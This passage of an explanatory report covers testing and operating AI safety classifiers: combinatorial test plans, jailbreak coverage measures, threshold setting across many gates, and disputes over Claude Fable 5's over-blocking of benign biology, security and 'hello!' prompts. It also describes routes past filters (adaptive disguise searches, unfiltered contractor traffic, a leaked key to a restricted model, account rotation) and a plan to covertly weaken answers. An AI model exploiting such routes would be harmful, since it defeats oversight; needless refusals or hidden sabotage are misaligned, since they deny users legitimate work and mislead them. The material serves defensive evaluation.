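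If a tester treats the altered image and the altered question as two factors with 20 values each, covering every pair of values requires all 400 combinations. Splitting each factor into the kind of change and its strength gives four factors. 25 tests then cover every pair of values, but 375 of the 400 combinations remain untested.

Many failures were in combinations that a smaller test suite would skip. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in their original form and with each single change, it got 28.7% wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations. Of the questions it also answered correctly under all 25 combinations of full-strength changes, it got 14.1% wrong under another combination. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figures were 25.8% and 11.4%. Wan and Wang reran both models' failures and reproduced about 90% of them, so random variation explains few.

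Qwen2.5-VL failed about 0.5% of its combined tests. If those failures had been scattered at random, it would have failed about 87% of the questions at least once, but it failed only 28.7% because it failed certain questions repeatedly. A filter's developer should therefore test some requests under many conditions, as well as writing new requests for each condition.

Wan and Wang also compared ways to choose 25 combined tests for each question. The table shows the share of fragile questions each method found.

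| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

In this study, pairwise arrays beat random choice, unlike the four-way tests in *STELLAR*, but using knowledge of where other models had failed worked much better. A provider that updates its filter regularly could use the previous version's misses in the same way. The learned order requires a large set of past results, and collecting one from scratch took at least 62,000 model calls. The study also tested only ordinary image noise and typing errors, so it doesn't show how well any of these methods would find an attacker's disguises.

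### Predicting combinations from their parts

Developers can predict a detector's catch rate on some untested combinations from its rates on the separate features. Suppose the SQL detector catches nearly every plain request, 95% of requests in Turkish, and 90% of requests placed below a long email thread. If the two difficulties act independently, it should catch about 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of Turkish requests below a long thread. A measured rate near 85% would support that assumption, while a rate of 60% would mean that the difficulties make each other worse and that the developer should test mixtures of them more heavily.

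In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) automated this for four image classifiers and one text classifier. They ran every test with one or two changes, trained a small model on the results and used that model to predict accuracy under three or four changes at once. The predictions for groups of tests were off by less than 7% overall, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer classifier runs. In the region with the strongest changes, where every test combined three changes, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

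The text classifier had to handle synonyms, typing errors, contractions and changes in punctuation, all of which ordinary users produce. The method predicts average accuracy, but an attacker needs only one mixture on which the detector does much worse than average, and the prediction may be wrong for that mixture.

### Measuring coverage inside the model

A developer who lists the factors by hand may leave out one that matters. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, instead measure which combinations of concepts a set of test prompts activates inside a language model. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record the activations in its middle layers and find the 64 directions along which those activations vary most. They treat each direction as a safety concept, although the directions don't come with names such as "virology". The activation of concept j by prompt x is

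fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, μ is their average over the 100 prompts, and vⱼ is the direction.

Pairwise concept coverage is the share of the 2,016 possible concept pairs for which at least one test prompt activates both concepts above a set level. Cluster coverage is the share of 32 clusters that the test prompts reach. The clusters come from grouping the 100 prompts by their patterns across all 64 concept activations.

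The researchers started with plain harmful prompts from two public datasets, then added either more plain prompts or the same number of successful jailbreak prompts. The table shows how much each addition raised coverage, averaged over three models.

| Dataset and measure | More plain prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ORBench, clusters | 13.2% | 26.8% |
| ORBench, pairs | 7.3% | 11.1% |
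| SorryBench, clusters | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| SorryBench, pairs | 6.0% | 6.9% |

Jailbreak prompts raised coverage more in every row, which suggests that they activate combinations of concepts that plain requests don't. The differences on SorryBench are small, though, and for one model, Vicuna, plain prompts raised pairwise coverage more (12.7% against 10.4%). Qwen had almost complete pairwise coverage from the start, so that measure couldn't show a difference for it.

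Wei and colleagues also tested whether coverage helps to find attacks that work. They took a pool of jailbreak prompts, 70% of which had failed, and selected batches that added the most coverage. After half the batches, the measures of concept combinations had selected an average of 115 successful attacks and the measures of single concepts 114. Tracking combinations therefore added almost nothing to tracking single concepts, though both did better than older measures based on individual neurons, which had selected 89.

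A provider could apply the same measures to its own guard model to find pairs of concepts that no test prompt activates together. This requires access to the guard's activations, and the method has only been tried on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Training for mixtures that nobody has listed

A developer can also use a covering array to choose the feature combinations in the training data. The developer gives each row, such as "SQL and summarising, no maths", to the model that writes the training requests. Each request gets a yes-or-no label for every feature, so one mixed request trains all the detectors. The developer can't include every mixture, so the detectors must also work on some that were absent from training.

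No published study seems to have trained a guard model on single disguises or single topics and then measured its miss rate on unseen mixtures of them. Studies of related problems give reason for caution. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on randomly selected held-back prompts, but 75.5% when the researchers withheld three types of attack from training. Of the randomly selected prompts, 70% began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

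Classifiers can also learn features specific to their training datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. Between 28% and 44% of the probes' most important features were tied to a particular dataset. A detector for mixed requests could fail in the same way if all its mixed examples come from one generator and share a style.

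Unfamiliar attack types and datasets may be harder than new mixtures of familiar parts. *SelfGuard* (2026) includes a test closer to the mixture problem, with prompts that combine an image and text. An earlier detector, HiddenDetect, had AUC scores between 0.73 and 0.95 on five sets of attacks. It scored only 0.66 (guessing would score 0.5) on prompts whose image and text were each harmless alone but harmful together. The bank's rule against emailing customer data to outsiders has the same structure, so detectors that recognise both parts may miss the forbidden combination.

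Training the main model has produced more encouraging evidence. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, researchers collected 16,901 attack techniques from 32 papers and reduced them to about 397 building blocks. Attacks published after August 15, 2024 were mostly combinations of a few blocks from earlier attacks. Dabas et al. (2026) then trained a model on varied combinations of blocks, which made it substantially more robust to unseen attacks. Including more kinds of blocks helped, but adding more data alone was not enough. Since 397 blocks make 78,606 pairs and over 10 million triples, such training has to use a sample of them.

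Those results concern a model's own refusals and may not carry over to a small guard. A provider can test this with a fairly small experiment. Eight features make 28 pairs, so it could train its detectors on 21 of them and compare miss rates on those pairs and the other seven. If the detectors miss a much larger share of requests from the seven, the training data needs more kinds of mixtures. The same experiment works for pairs of disguises.

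### A test plan for eight gated features

Suppose Ana's provider now sells eight features: maths, SQL, summarising, translation, contract drafting, penetration testing, virology and toxicology. It has one detector for each and has already checked the permission software on every pairing. The rest of the plan has four parts.

**Pairwise array.** The developer chooses five factors:

| Factor | Values |
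|---|---|
| Locked feature that the request needs | The 8 features |
| Other feature in the request | The 8 features |
| Disguise | None, or one of 7 kinds |
| Language | 5 languages |
| Position of the forbidden part | Start, middle or end |

When the first two factors have the same value, the request needs only that one feature. The full grid has 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 7,680 cells. A pairwise array needs at least 64 rows because the two feature factors have 64 pairs of values. A standard construction covers every pair of values across all five factors in 64 rows.

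With 38 forbidden requests per row, the developer needs 2,432 requests in total. Each locked feature appears in eight rows, so it gets 304 requests. If the feature's detector catches all 304, its average miss rate across these conditions is probably under 1%. Any particular pair of features gets only 38 requests, and catching all 38 shows only that the miss rate for that pair is probably under 7.6%.

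A developer might be able to drop language as a factor, since translation hardly affected the best guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested. But those guards are large commercial models, so a developer using a small detector should test whether translation affects it before dropping the factor.

The developer gives extra weight to dangerous pairs of features, because missing a virology request disguised as translation could do far more harm than missing an SQL request disguised as maths. The developer picks six such pairs and raises each from 38 requests to 300, which adds 1,572 requests. In the array, each pair of features appears with only one disguise and one language, so the extra requests should use other disguises and languages. Pairs should also get extra requests if they caused misses in an earlier version of the classifier, or if it did worse on them than its results on each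 feature alone predicted.

The developer adds 1,000 requests that need three or more features or stack several disguises, choosing the mixtures at random. If the filter misses 1% of such requests, the sample will almost certainly include at least one miss. If it catches all 1,000, its average miss rate on such requests is probably under 0.3%. A rare mixture that always gets through could still be absent from the sample.

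The last part is an adaptive search that starts with requests the detectors only narrowly blocked. An automated attacker changes the disguise, language or accompanying feature, keeps the versions with the lowest scores and repeats the process. A separate model has to confirm that each version still needs the locked feature. For virology and toxicology, the provider should add human red-teamers. The search looks for failures, so the developer shouldn't combine its results with the miss rates from the other parts. The number of attempts needed to find each new weakness is a better measure.

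Before the search, the plan uses 5,004 forbidden requests, about a fifteenth of the 76,500 needed to test each locked set separately. The developer also needs a similar number of harmless requests with the same disguises, languages and lengths, because without them a detector that blocks everything unusual would pass. After retraining the detectors on any misses, the developer should write new requests for the same 64 rows, since the old ones would mainly test whether the detectors had learned those examples.

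## Setting thresholds when several gates run at once

A provider that has trained and tested eight detectors still has to choose a threshold for each one, and every extra detector adds another chance of a false alarm.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.05% flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

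That may be acceptable for automatic refusal. The filter refuses only one harmless request in 2,000, and the service prevents one harmful answer for every 53 or so wrongful refusals. This is a good trade if the answer would have helped someone make a nerve agent, and a bad one if it would have been a rude limerick. In general, blocking a request is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false positive,

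where p is the probability that the request is harmful. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false positive, the filter should block whenever p is above about 0.1%.

A classifier's score usually isn't this p, because training data contains a far higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic does. In the *HaloGuard 1.0* data, 35% of prompts are harmful. Suppose a classifier trained on that mix scores a request at 0.5, and one in 100,000 requests to the service is harmful. If the training prompts otherwise resemble real traffic, the probability that this request is harmful is only about 0.002%. Providers therefore choose a threshold by measuring how many harmless requests it would block.

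Human review of every flag is much less practical. At three minutes each, 5,095 flags a day would take about 255 hours to review, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would find about three harmful requests among 160 flags, and might well start dismissing flags out of habit. Users would also have to wait for the reviewer's decision.

Reviewing accounts takes less time than reviewing individual requests. If false positives fell at random, only about one in 6,500 users who send 200 requests a month would get three or more in that month, while someone trying to break the filter would soon be flagged dozens of times. But false positives tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as biologists, so reviewers also have to read what those users asked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over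 many requests and to find false positives.

Rarity is a much smaller problem for gates on paid features. If 2% of 10 million requests from customers who haven't paid for SQL need it, a gate with the same error rates catches 190,000 of them and wrongly blocks 4,900 other requests. About 97% of its blocks are correct.

### What each extra gate adds

If k gates each have a false positive rate of f, and their errors are independent, a permitted request gets past all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The filter therefore blocks it with probability

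1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Gates | Total if each gate has 1% | Total if each gate has 0.1% | Rate per gate for a total of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.033% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.0125% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% | 0.005% |

The total false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates. Holding it down requires stricter thresholds, which miss more forbidden requests. Suppose a detector's scores for permitted and forbidden requests form two bell curves of equal width, and it catches 95% of forbidden requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Cutting that rate to 0.0125%, so that eight such gates total 0.1%, lowers the catch rate to about 86% and nearly triples the miss rate.

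Rates this low are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a gate's false positive rate is below 0.0125%, the developer needs to test it on about 24,000 permitted requests without a single false positive. Ordinary chat logs can supply these for a weapons filter, because nearly every request in them is harmless. For the SQL gate, the developer first has to remove the many requests for SQL. If one is overlooked in every 8,000 requests and the gate flags it, that alone brings the measured false positive rate to 0.0125%.

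### When gates make the same mistakes

Errors are rarely independent. A question about a fever after a snakebite might wrongly trigger both the virology gate and the toxicology gate, but the filter can only block it once. Whatever the correlation, the total false positive rate F satisfies

max(f₁, …, f_k) ≤ F ≤ f₁ + … + f_k.

The total false positive rate, F, equals the largest single rate if the gate with that rate also blocks every request the others wrongly block. It equals the sum of the rates if no two gates wrongly block the same request. For eight gates at 1% each, F is between 1% and 8%. If their errors are independent, F is 7.7%, near the top of the range because independent errors this rare seldom coincide.

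The upper limit guarantees that eight gates, each with a false-positive rate of 0.0125%, have a combined rate of no more than 0.1%, however their errors are related. If the false positives overlap a lot, the combined rate will be well below 0.1%, and the provider will have accepted more misses than the 0.1% limit required.

Measuring the total false-positive rate directly avoids this waste. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false positives within set limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test for needless refusals. For single-turn WildChat queries, the limit was 5%.

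With 20 candidate thresholds per classifier, two classifiers have 400 combinations, but eight have 25.6 billion. Instead of testing every combination, a provider with eight gates could start with every threshold so high that almost nothing triggers it, then repeatedly lower whichever threshold prevents the most harm per additional false positive until the total false positive rate reaches the limit. The gates would probably end up with unequal shares of the allowed false positives. Virology might get 0.05%, toxicology and penetration testing 0.02% each, and the five commercial features 0.002% each, for a total of 0.1%.

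When any gate can block a request by itself, the system blocks fewer harmless requests if the gates' false positives overlap. Anthropic's system averages the scores of its probe and external classifier, so it benefits when the two make different mistakes. If either could block alone, those differences would produce more false positives.

### Users with more locked features

Only the detectors for a customer's locked features can block that customer's requests. If the detectors for maths, SQL and summarising each have a false positive rate of 1%, a customer with one feature locked loses about 1% of their permitted requests, a customer with two locked loses about 2%, and a new customer with all three locked loses about 3%. Customers who haven't bought anything yet therefore get the most false alarms, which could discourage them from buying.

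The provider could even this out by dividing a fixed allowance F equally among each customer's m locked features, so that each gate gets F/m. With eight features, each detector would need at most eight thresholds, one for each possible value of m, or 64 in all. That is far fewer than the provider would need if it set thresholds separately for each of the 255 possible sets of locked features.

The drawback is that customers with everything locked would face the most lenient gates. Someone looking for help with a virus could open a new account and face a weaker virology gate than a verified security professional whose only locked features are virology and toxicology. Gates on dangerous features should therefore have the same threshold for everyone without access, and only gates on commercial features should vary. The developer has to test a varying gate at its most lenient threshold to find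 its worst miss rate.

Evidence about the user is a better reason for different thresholds. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misuse after reading a request are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the request. If an identity check cuts a user's prior odds of misuse by a factor of ten, that evidence must be ten times as strong to justify a block. For a well-calibrated classifier, this means raising the threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3, on the logit scale. Anthropic gives approved security professionals classifiers that block less, but this change also permits more kinds of work, so it isn't purely a change of threshold.

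### Refusal rates of Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They then ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting its outputs affect users, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Both figures include correct flags as well as mistakes, but nearly all flags are probably mistakes because harmful requests are so rare.

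The production rate was half the calibrated rate because the two sets of requests differ. It could be higher on another service. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry-related queries than on general traffic, which is expected because the filter targets chemical weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first generation, but its own table gives 0.073% for the "last generation". The lower figure comes from a later version of the old design, with separate input and output classifiers, that Cunningham and colleagues built for their own tests. That version covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, so a narrower scope doesn't explain its lower refusal rate. The stricter calibration on WildChat is a more likely reason.

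The units may also differ. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, while the newer figures are shares of queries. Because each query in a conversation can be refused, a rate of 0.073% per query would mean that about 0.36% of five-query conversations contain at least one refusal, if refusals were independent. Neither paper gives enough detail to convert one figure into the other.

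The newest system refused about a third less than the rebuilt one, rather than 87% less. The single exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These systems guarded different models at different times, so the small gaps between them may reflect changes in traffic.

### Fallback rates of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's filters triggered far more often, because its launch policy covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects very different figures from outside evaluators. A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless exam questions.

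| Measured by | What counts as one case | Share blocked or sent to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A user session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | A task from a set of ten benchmarks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | A long task with many steps | About 35% |
| The 120-question test | An exam question, half of them on biology, chemistry or medicine | 36% |
| Vals AI | A biology or cybersecurity question | Nearly 100% |

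Fallback rates per session and per request can differ widely. If a session had 20 requests and fallbacks were independent, a 5% rate per session would mean only 0.26% per request. The rate per session also counts a session with one fallback the same as a session with ten. A low rate per request can still interrupt many long tasks, because each step is another chance to trigger the filter. If each step had an independent 1% chance, 35% of 43-step tasks would trigger it at least once. Under the same assumption, a provider that held the combined rate of all its gates to 0.1% per request would still interrupt about 5% of sessions with 50 requests.

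The mix of subjects affects the overall block rate even more. In the 120-question test, Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry, 8 of 15 on college medicine and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on maths, philosophy and econometrics. In total, it blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine, or 72%. If those subjects had made up 5% of the questions instead of half, the same filter would have blocked 3.6% overall, and at 11% it would have blocked about 8%. One filter with unchanged thresholds could therefore produce block rates like those from Anthropic, Artificial Analysis and this test.

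Vals AI's scores show the same effect. Fable 5's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals were counted as failures instead of being passed to Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of those questions.

Two tests labelled "cybersecurity" can also contain different kinds of questions. Vals AI found refusals on nearly all its cyber questions, but the small test found none on 15 exam questions about computer security. The classifier may have reacted to practical tasks but not to textbook knowledge. With only 15 questions, a true block rate as high as 18% could also have produced no blocks.

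Finally, the filter kept changing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade, but the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

### The dispute over blocking too much

An average under 5% did little to reassure people who worked in the blocked subjects. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from the first two days. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation, reported a switch to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one where the only message was "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said the filter flagged the word "cancer".

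The security veteran Matt Suiche complained that requests for secure code also led to a downgrade, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). He guessed that the filter relied on keywords. His complaint is serious because in July Anthropic listed secure coding among the benign uses its classifiers should not block. According to AIChief, Suiche found the problem understandable at such an early stage.

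Anthropic justified starting with broad blocking by what the model could do. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions, and said at launch that it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Blocking broadly also meant that users in other fields didn't have to wait.

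Anthropic also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. When a false positive does less damage, blocking is justified at a lower probability of harm. The argument applied less to developers, because a prompt flagged in the API, the interface that programs use to call the model, got no answer unless the developer had turned on the fallback.

The complaints show that an average can hide how heavily a few users are affected, but they don't show how often Fable 5 blocked harmless work. Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Claburn asked for refusal figures. The clearest example is requests about building frontier language models. Fortune reported that Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than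 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% or more of their requests would be affected.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected much more strongly to the hidden limits than to the visible ones. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called the biology and cyber filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why AI research didn't get a visible classifier too. Anthropic made that change within days. Hidden limits also make thresholds harder to calibrate, since users can't report false positives they don't notice.

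Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's July post uses the term for any block on a benign prompt, including those in the safety margin. The company's system card for Fable 5.1 uses it for blocks that the classifier "is not intended to" make. When the policy was to block most biology, a block on a high-school biology question was a false positive by the July definition, but arguably not by the system card's.

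Over-blocking also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then Anthropic had narrowed its biology and cyber safeguards. But it kept a wide safety margin around cyber requests to Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking, and its cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

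## Running the filter: exemptions, routes, fallbacks and repairs

Thresholds matter only for requests that reach the filter. If the filter misses a share m of the forbidden requests it reads, and a share r of all forbidden requests take a route that avoids it, the overall miss rate is

r + (1 − r) × m.

With m = 5% and r = 2%, that comes to 6.9%. But an attacker who learns of the open route will send everything through it, so for that attacker r is 100% and the quality of the classifier makes no difference.

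### Eleven months without a biology filter

Anthropic disclosed a route of this kind in its August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026). Like other developers, the company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the model, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

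The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking and logging. Without logs, nobody received an alert when a contractor asked for something forbidden, and staff could find such requests later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

The vendors that employed the contractors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Many had no screening that would have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

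Anthropic had been careful with the exemptions it granted deliberately. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), from the month the gap opened, describes manual checks on each exempt customer's legitimacy, compliance record and information security. The company also hired outside firms to watch for stolen access keys, especially those from exempt organisations. Anthropic considered misuse of exemptions unlikely.

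After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent during the affected period. Constantin reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that gave an attacker actionable help, according to *AI AgentSecurity &amp; Supply Chain* (2026).

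This is fairly reassuring, with two reservations. First, the result depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this from the red-teaming, since it presumably knows which contractors were told to ask for dangerous biology and can check what share of their transcripts the model flagged. Second, an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have left transcripts that look like red-teaming. Those would be among the 378, so someone should compare the 378 with the exercises the contractors were assigned.

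Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not cover the contractor platforms. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company has since changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". He also describes a case in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and could then talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz now thinks that if someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they bypassed them without a jailbreak.

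### Checks that would have caught it

The provider lists every route by which text can reach the model, including apps, the developer interface, cloud resellers, internal tools and feedback platforms. Every day, a program sends a test request down each route and checks that the filter blocks and logs it. This test would have revealed the fault within a day if the affected route had been on the list.

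The February report suggests that the contractor route might not have been on the list. To find unlisted routes, the provider can compare the number of requests the main model answered with the number the classifier scored. This is probably the most useful check, because it works even if everyone has forgotten the route exists. A gap of 133 million exchanges over eleven months is about 400,000 a day, which is hard to overlook.

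When blocking is turned off for internal testers, the classifier can still score each request and save the result. Testers may need answers that the filter would block, but they seldom need their requests to go unrecorded. Anthropic's later system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the contractor platforms would have produced about 66,500 flags, or 200 a day. The true number could be far from this, because the 2025 classifiers differed from the later system and the contractors' requests differed from ordinary traffic. Still, a busy platform with no flags at all should make someone suspicious.

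**Expiry dates on exemptions.** If the flag had lapsed every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about eleven times and state who was using it. People can renew things without thinking, so the filter should come back on if nobody renews the exemption. Giving exemptions to named people also helps, because a setting meant for staff could then not have covered 50,000 outsiders on the same platform.

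### Responding to a flag

When the filter does run and flags a request, the provider has several possible responses.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The verdict, immediately | The answer |
| Fall back to a weaker model and say so | The verdict, immediately | Some quality |
| Allow and monitor | Nothing at the time | Some privacy, if staff read the conversation |
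| Suspend the account | That something raised suspicion, perhaps not what | All access, until an appeal succeeds |

An immediate verdict helps an attacker search for requests that get past the filter, as it did in *DARWIN*. More detailed verdicts help both legitimate users and attackers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the developer interface for Fable 5 returned machine-readable refusal codes for flagged requests from June 11, 2026. These codes let a customer's program handle a block properly, but they also let an attacker's program track which attempts were blocked.

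For Ana's SQL gate, this hardly matters. The service should tell her that the request needs SQL and offer to sell it to her.

A fallback still gives an honest user an answer after a false positive, but it protects only against things the weaker model can't do. Opus 4.8, which receives Fable 5's blocked cyber requests, was one of the weaker models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If Opus 4.8's own safeguards let such a request through, the attacker gets much the same answer as Fable 5 would have given.

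Providers can also secretly weaken the answer, as Anthropic at first did with requests about AI research. This hides the classifier's verdict from attackers, but an honest user may spend hours looking for a mistake in their own work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

Allowing a request and monitoring it suits activities such as scanning public systems, where one answer does little damage, but it is a poor choice for requests about nerve agents.

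Suspension is the harshest response, so it needs more evidence than one flag. With a false positive rate of 0.05% and independent errors, a user who sends 200 requests a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag each month and a 70% chance over a year. A provider that suspended accounts at the first flag would therefore wrongly suspend most such users within a year.

Suspending accounts after several flags, though, makes searching for a jailbreak much harder. Testers of Anthropic's probe system needed about 198,000 queries to find one serious vulnerability, and more than 5% of those queries were refused, which is at least 9,900 refusals. If Anthropic had closed each account after three refusals, the testers would have needed about 3,300 accounts. Attackers do open new accounts, and providers close many of them. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million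 account bans from July to December 2025, for violations of all kinds.

### The suspension and repair of Fable 5

The export controls of June 12, 2026 required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Software can easily apply a rule about who may use a model once the provider knows the relevant fact about each user, in this case nationality.

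Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government and trained a classifier to block the technique. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day.

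In 2025, Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, and to need weeks or months when an attack required a new kind of defence. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days, but negotiations took up some of that time, so we can't tell from this how long the repair took.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but this figure is less informative because Anthropic has not published how many attempts it is based on or how much they varied. Known attacks are easier to train against than adapted ones. An attacker who adapts the technique may still get past a classifier that has learned only the version Amazon reported, much as the attacker in *DARWIN* got past Qwen3Guard.

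An attacker can keep retrying even without adapting. Anthropic says the information that gets through may not be detailed enough to help them, which makes retrying less worthwhile.

A better test of the repair would be to give the technique to people who hadn't worked on the classifier, let them modify the technique until it worked again, and publish how long they needed. Anthropic did open a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The number of extra false positives the new classifier causes is also missing.

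### How serious is a jailbreak?

The two sides in June had no agreed way to say how bad Amazon's finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

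| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do it | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

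If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse, but they may not lower it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

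The draft uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a jailbreak's score depends on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0.

Amazon's technique would probably score CJS-0 as well, since weaker models could do everything it got Fable 5 to do. If so, the government took Fable 5 away from all its users over a finding in the scale's lowest category.

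There are reasons to be wary of that conclusion. Anthropic ran the comparison and drafted the scale, and it has an interest in low scores. The baseline is also a problem, because a jailbreak's score falls whenever a competitor releases a model with the same ability, even if that model has worse safeguards. If every company measures its jailbreaks against the others' models, all the models could become steadily more dangerous while each new jailbreak gets a low score. But blocking a capability in one model does little good if attackers can get it from five others, and a scale that ignored this would lead developers to work on the wrong problems. An assessment by a government institute, with a baseline it chose itself, would at least avoid the conflict of interest.

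### Tasks spread over many requests

Severity scores and block rates mostly concern what an attacker can get from a particular prompt or technique, but Anthropic's main threat model for weapons involves longer use. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a person without expert training would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It was less sure about short interactions, since someone might get a good plan in one sitting and carry it out without the model.

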